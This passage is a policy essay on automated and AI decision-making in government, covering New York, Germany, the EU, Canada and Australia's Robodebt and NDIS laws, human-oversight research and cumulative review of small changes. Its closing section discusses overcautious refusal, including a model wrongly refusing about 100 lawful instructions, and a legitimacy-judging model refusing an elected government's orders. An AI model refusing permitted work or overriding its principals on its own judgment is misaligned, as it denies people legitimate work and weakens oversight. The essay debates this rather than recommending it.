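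The doctrine of inherently governmental functions allows a contractor to gather facts, draft options and recommend a decision, as long as an official makes the decision. In 2007 GAO examined 117 descriptions of contracted work at the Department of Homeland Security. More than half covered services that closely supported inherently governmental functions, such as developing policy, and officials generally had not assessed the risk that contractors' judgement would influence the government's decisions. Each contract could comply with the doctrine while the department came to depend on outsiders. An agency could use AI in the same way, with software preparing every decision and an employee signing it. Extending the doctrine to preparatory work would close this gap, but it would also forbid much harmless help.

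New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) does apply to small steps. Its latest amendment, published by the New York State Senate (2026), forbids state and local employers from giving an AI system duties that employees currently perform. It also forbids uses of AI that cause employees to lose their positions or that reduce their hours, wages or benefits.

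The sponsors of New York's LOADinG Act originally wanted much more. In a statement, the New York State Assembly promised an inventory of AI systems, regular testing, human oversight, protection for workers and a ban on using AI to decide public assistance claims. *New York's LOADinG Act*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law, describes what happened to these proposals.

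| Enacted | Human review and impact assessments | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required from a later date | State agencies |
| February 2025 | Repealed | State agencies, but no longer for future duties |
| December 2025 | Partly restored, from a later date | Extended to school districts and public universities |
| February 2026 | Repealed again | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

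NYSUT (2025), a teachers' union, described the February 2025 version of the law as requiring continued human review of automated decisions, while the Manhattan Institute says it removed that requirement. Both say it increased protection for staff. *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the union CSEA, presents the law to members only as protection from displacement. Over four enactments, a law about accountability for AI became mostly a law about jobs, though its title still refers to oversight of automated decisions.

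Protecting jobs is an indirect way to protect a goal. Staff who keep their duties also keep their discretion and can still object to an improper order, but the staff protections do not require them to treat claimants correctly. The Act exempts basic rule-based automation, so a simple program that closes incomplete claims might be lawful. The Act also covers only work that employees already do, so an agency may give a new programme to AI from the first day. As old programmes end, the protected share of the agency's work will shrink. The protections expire on 1 July 2028.

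The Manhattan Institute mainly objects that the law forbids the most valuable uses of AI even where nobody would lose a job or any money. It cites an estimate that saving one minute on each of 143 million repetitive transactions a year in the UK's central government would free about 1,200 person-years of work. It found no formal disputes under the law so far, although such disputes often stay private for a year or more.

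Germany's general law on administrative procedure, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor room for judgement. The rule took effect on 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling. Before a discretionary decision can be fully automated, the legislature must publicly remove the discretion, as the Dutch parliament did for student grants in 1986.

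The German rule has large gaps, though. It doesn't apply if an official signs a decision that software prepared. A vague legal term doesn't automatically count as room for judgement, because German courts can usually review how an agency interprets it. Social benefits have a separate code with a looser rule, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The general rule's limit on automation also gives legislators who want cheaper administration a reason to remove discretion from the law, even where that discretion benefits claimants.

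### Keeping a person in the loop

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a loophole by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an official's signature might not be enough to exempt a decision from the rule if she nearly always follows the software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article so that a firm could automate a decision needed for a contract even when a person could have made it.

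The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Systems that decide who gets public benefits count as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

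Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019 and revised in 2025, requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. A federal department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The department has to update its assessment when the system's function or scope changes, so a single system can't grow unnoticed. But each assessment covers only one system, so the benefits office's eight replacements might each have scored low.

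All three rules assume that reviewers notice mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He argued that human oversight can also make flawed software look acceptable and shift the blame to the reviewer. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the task and that its staff can oversee it. The public could then examine that evidence.

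Later experiments mostly support Green's pessimism. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) tested how simulated AI recommendations affected 528 people's choices of job applicants. People who had no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and non-white applicants about equally often, but people given severely biased recommendations followed them about 90% of the time. In an experiment on hiring and lending by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

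Training may not keep staff from being misled by an AI's wrong advice. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those given correct advice scored about 85%, while those given deliberately wrong advice in half the cases scored about 73%.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, however, found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human adviser in three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. All of these experiments used short tasks with invented cases. A real caseworker can phone the claimant, but she also has a queue of cases and may have stopped paying close attention months ago. The Michigan fraud findings are better evidence of what happens in an agency. The state later reversed 44% of those that investigators had confirmed.

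Even an excellent reviewer would struggle to notice a gradual change. After its first replacement, the benefits office refused 27 more of every 1,000 eligible claimants. Only half of claimants are eligible, so an official who reviews 20 claims a day would see roughly one extra refusal every four days. By the next replacement, that would seem normal. The random sample of claims that people decide without seeing the AI's answer is much better for detecting a trend.

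### Australia after Robodebt

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body that could monitor and audit them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It then moved slowly. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports.

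Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has tried to speed this up with a bill she introduced in September (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out both recommendations. It would require risk assessments and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still developing its own safeguards, according to a news report on Chaney's website (2026).

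Australia's Parliament has been authorising automation one law at a time. By 2024 it had passed 46 provisions that allow a computer to make decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). Many contain no safeguards. Legislators voted on every one, but even open votes don't ensure that anyone considers the provisions together.

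The latest addition concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for about 774,000 people. The bill passed in August 2026 and became law on the 20th, according to Weisenberger's sharply critical article *Robodebt encore?* (2026). As introduced, it let the head of the agency automate decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement, which Brennan and colleagues believe no Australian law had expressly allowed before. Germany's general rule forbids automating such decisions. The bill also replaced the usual internal review of automated decisions with a power for the agency's head to step in when they see fit, according to an opinion article from the University of Technology Sydney (2026).

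The government describes the power more modestly, as covering administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) explains an amendment that requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's list of later Senate amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), includes none on automation. The seven-day rule could reveal small steps as well as large ones, but a week is very little time to object, and readers would have to work out the combined effect of the steps themselves.

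The new law also aims to limit the scheme's cost. The government wants to reduce projected spending from more than $70 billion to about $55 billion by 2030, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). Refusing support that the law still promises would be evidence of a hidden change of goal, but lower spending alone would not, because the government announced that it wanted to spend less.

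Two older systems show what happens without firm rules. Assessors of older people who need home care must accept the funding result that a software tool produces, so they can't act as a safeguard, however many the department employs. The Ombudsman is investigating the tool. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that some of the most severe automated penalties for jobseekers were due to resume in late October 2026, more than two years after the government began suspending them. The department says it is changing the software and improving staff training, but advocates say it hasn't shown how it has dealt with the unlawful decisions.

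### Reviewing the total

An institution can act without waiting for a legislature. Before its first replacement, it can write down what it thinks its formal goal requires, measure how well it meets that goal, and set a limit on the total change it will accept. Anyone proposing a later replacement then has to state its expected effect and the sum of all the effects so far. With a 5% limit, the benefits office would have had to stop at the second replacement.

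The limit is useful only if managers can't reset the baseline. If they could switch to last year's figures, the office would soon be comparing each step with the one before it again. The body that set the formal goal, such as a legislature or a firm's board, should approve any new baseline in public. An outside auditor should do the measuring where possible. Australia's audit office, for example, estimated that the system that calculates pensions had underpaid people by $1.33 billion and overpaid them by $3.67 billion over three years, according to Brennan and colleagues. Counting errors in both directions matters because agencies have more reason to look for overpayments than for underpayments.

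The main objection to cumulative review is that it treats the old institution as the standard. The Arkansas nurses may have been too generous to some people and too strict with others, and the welfare offices of the 1960s pried into mothers' private lives. An agency that used their decisions as its baseline would get a warning whenever it improved. When an agency gets a warning, it should therefore investigate which decisions were right, and use only those findings to decide whether to reverse a step. These investigations take skilled people away from other work, and some will find that the warning came from an outside event, such as a recession.

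Expiry dates make someone reconsider an arrangement even if nobody has noticed a problem. An agency might authorise each AI system for three years and require fresh evidence before renewing it. But if eight authorisations expire on eight different dates, managers will again judge the systems one at a time. A common date would make them review the whole arrangement. New York has a common date, 1 July 2028, but it applies to the protections rather than to the use of AI, which agencies may continue.

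Renewal can easily become a formality, especially when nobody could do the work if the system stopped. When a court stopped Arkansas from using its algorithm, applications piled up within weeks because federal officials had ruled out the old method. An agency can credibly threaten to let a system expire only if it has both the staff and the legal authority to take the work back.

The number of staff this requires depends mostly on how fast they can train others. Suppose AI decides all 16,000 of the benefits office's claims each year until a court orders the office to switch it off. The office then needs seven or eight full-time officials to decide the claims, at 45 minutes each. Suppose also, optimistically, that each experienced official can train two newcomers in six months while still handling a full caseload.

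| Practised officials kept | After six months | After a year | Largest backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody to train newcomers | Nobody to train newcomers | Grows by 16,000 claims a year |
| One | 3 officials | 9 officials | About 11,700 claims |
| Three | 9 officials | 9 officials | About 4,800 claims |

Keeping three officials costs about 40% of the wages that the office would otherwise save on deciding claims. A budget office will ask why it should pay people to do work that software does more cheaply. The best answer is that one official could decide the random sample while the others handled appeals and unusual claims. The officials would also know enough about the work to investigate when the total change passed its limit. The expense is hardest to justify where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, so an agency could reasonably keep no reserve staff for booking meeting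 rooms.

### Models that refuse

The last group of safeguards would make the AI system refuse certain orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Developers would train these agents to refuse to break the law even when a superior orders it. This would restore some of the protection an agency loses when it replaces officials who might have refused illegal orders.

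AI systems would have to follow a broad set of legal requirements, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. These would clearly rule out an order to jail a critic without trial. They might not have ruled out Robodebt, because its fault lay in a calculation under social security law, and a model asked to run the scheme in 2017 would have found respectable opinions both for and against its legality.

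A cautious model would also refuse many lawful instructions. Suppose an agency gives a model 10,000 instructions, ten of them unlawful. If the model refuses 90% of the unlawful instructions and 1% of the lawful ones, it will refuse nine unlawful instructions and about 100 lawful ones. Staff who found that about 92% of refusals were mistakes would soon look for a way around them. In doubtful cases, it would be better for the model to pause and send the question to a lawyer outside the manager's chain of command. This would cause delays, but it would still stop some unlawful instructions if the lawyer were independent enough to say no.

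Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a narrower rule about power. Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, whatever instructions or arguments it receives. It is supposed to judge the legitimacy of less extreme attempts to gain power by considering whether the person is using a fair process, such as an election, or relying on fraud or coercion, whether courts and a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution doesn't cover some models that Anthropic trains for specialised uses, so an agency buying one of those would have to ask what rules apply.

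Neither proposal is designed to detect the change in the benefits office's goal, since each of the eight steps could be lawful and ordinary, and none involves seizing power. A model would be more likely to detect it if the office gave it the full log of changes and the text of the statute, and asked it every few months whether the changes were moving decisions away from the law's purpose. This would cost little money, but a model from the same vendor as the system it checks might miss the same problems, and somebody would still have to act on the answer.

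Someone also has to decide what a model refuses. The vendor knows the model best, but voters can't remove the vendor, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly a government may look for another supplier. If the agency decides, its head can remove a restriction just when it is most needed. A legislature has the strongest claim to set the minimum that every vendor's models must refuse, and courts could settle disputes about what the law requires. Vendors could add their own limits if they disclosed them before an agency signed a contract.

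The objection to giving legislatures this power is that a government that controls parliament could legalise what it wants to do and then require every model to comply. Law-following AI would obey, while a model trained to judge legitimacy might refuse. That refusal could be a protection or a private company overruling an elected government, depending on how bad the law is, and people will disagree about that most in the cases where it matters.
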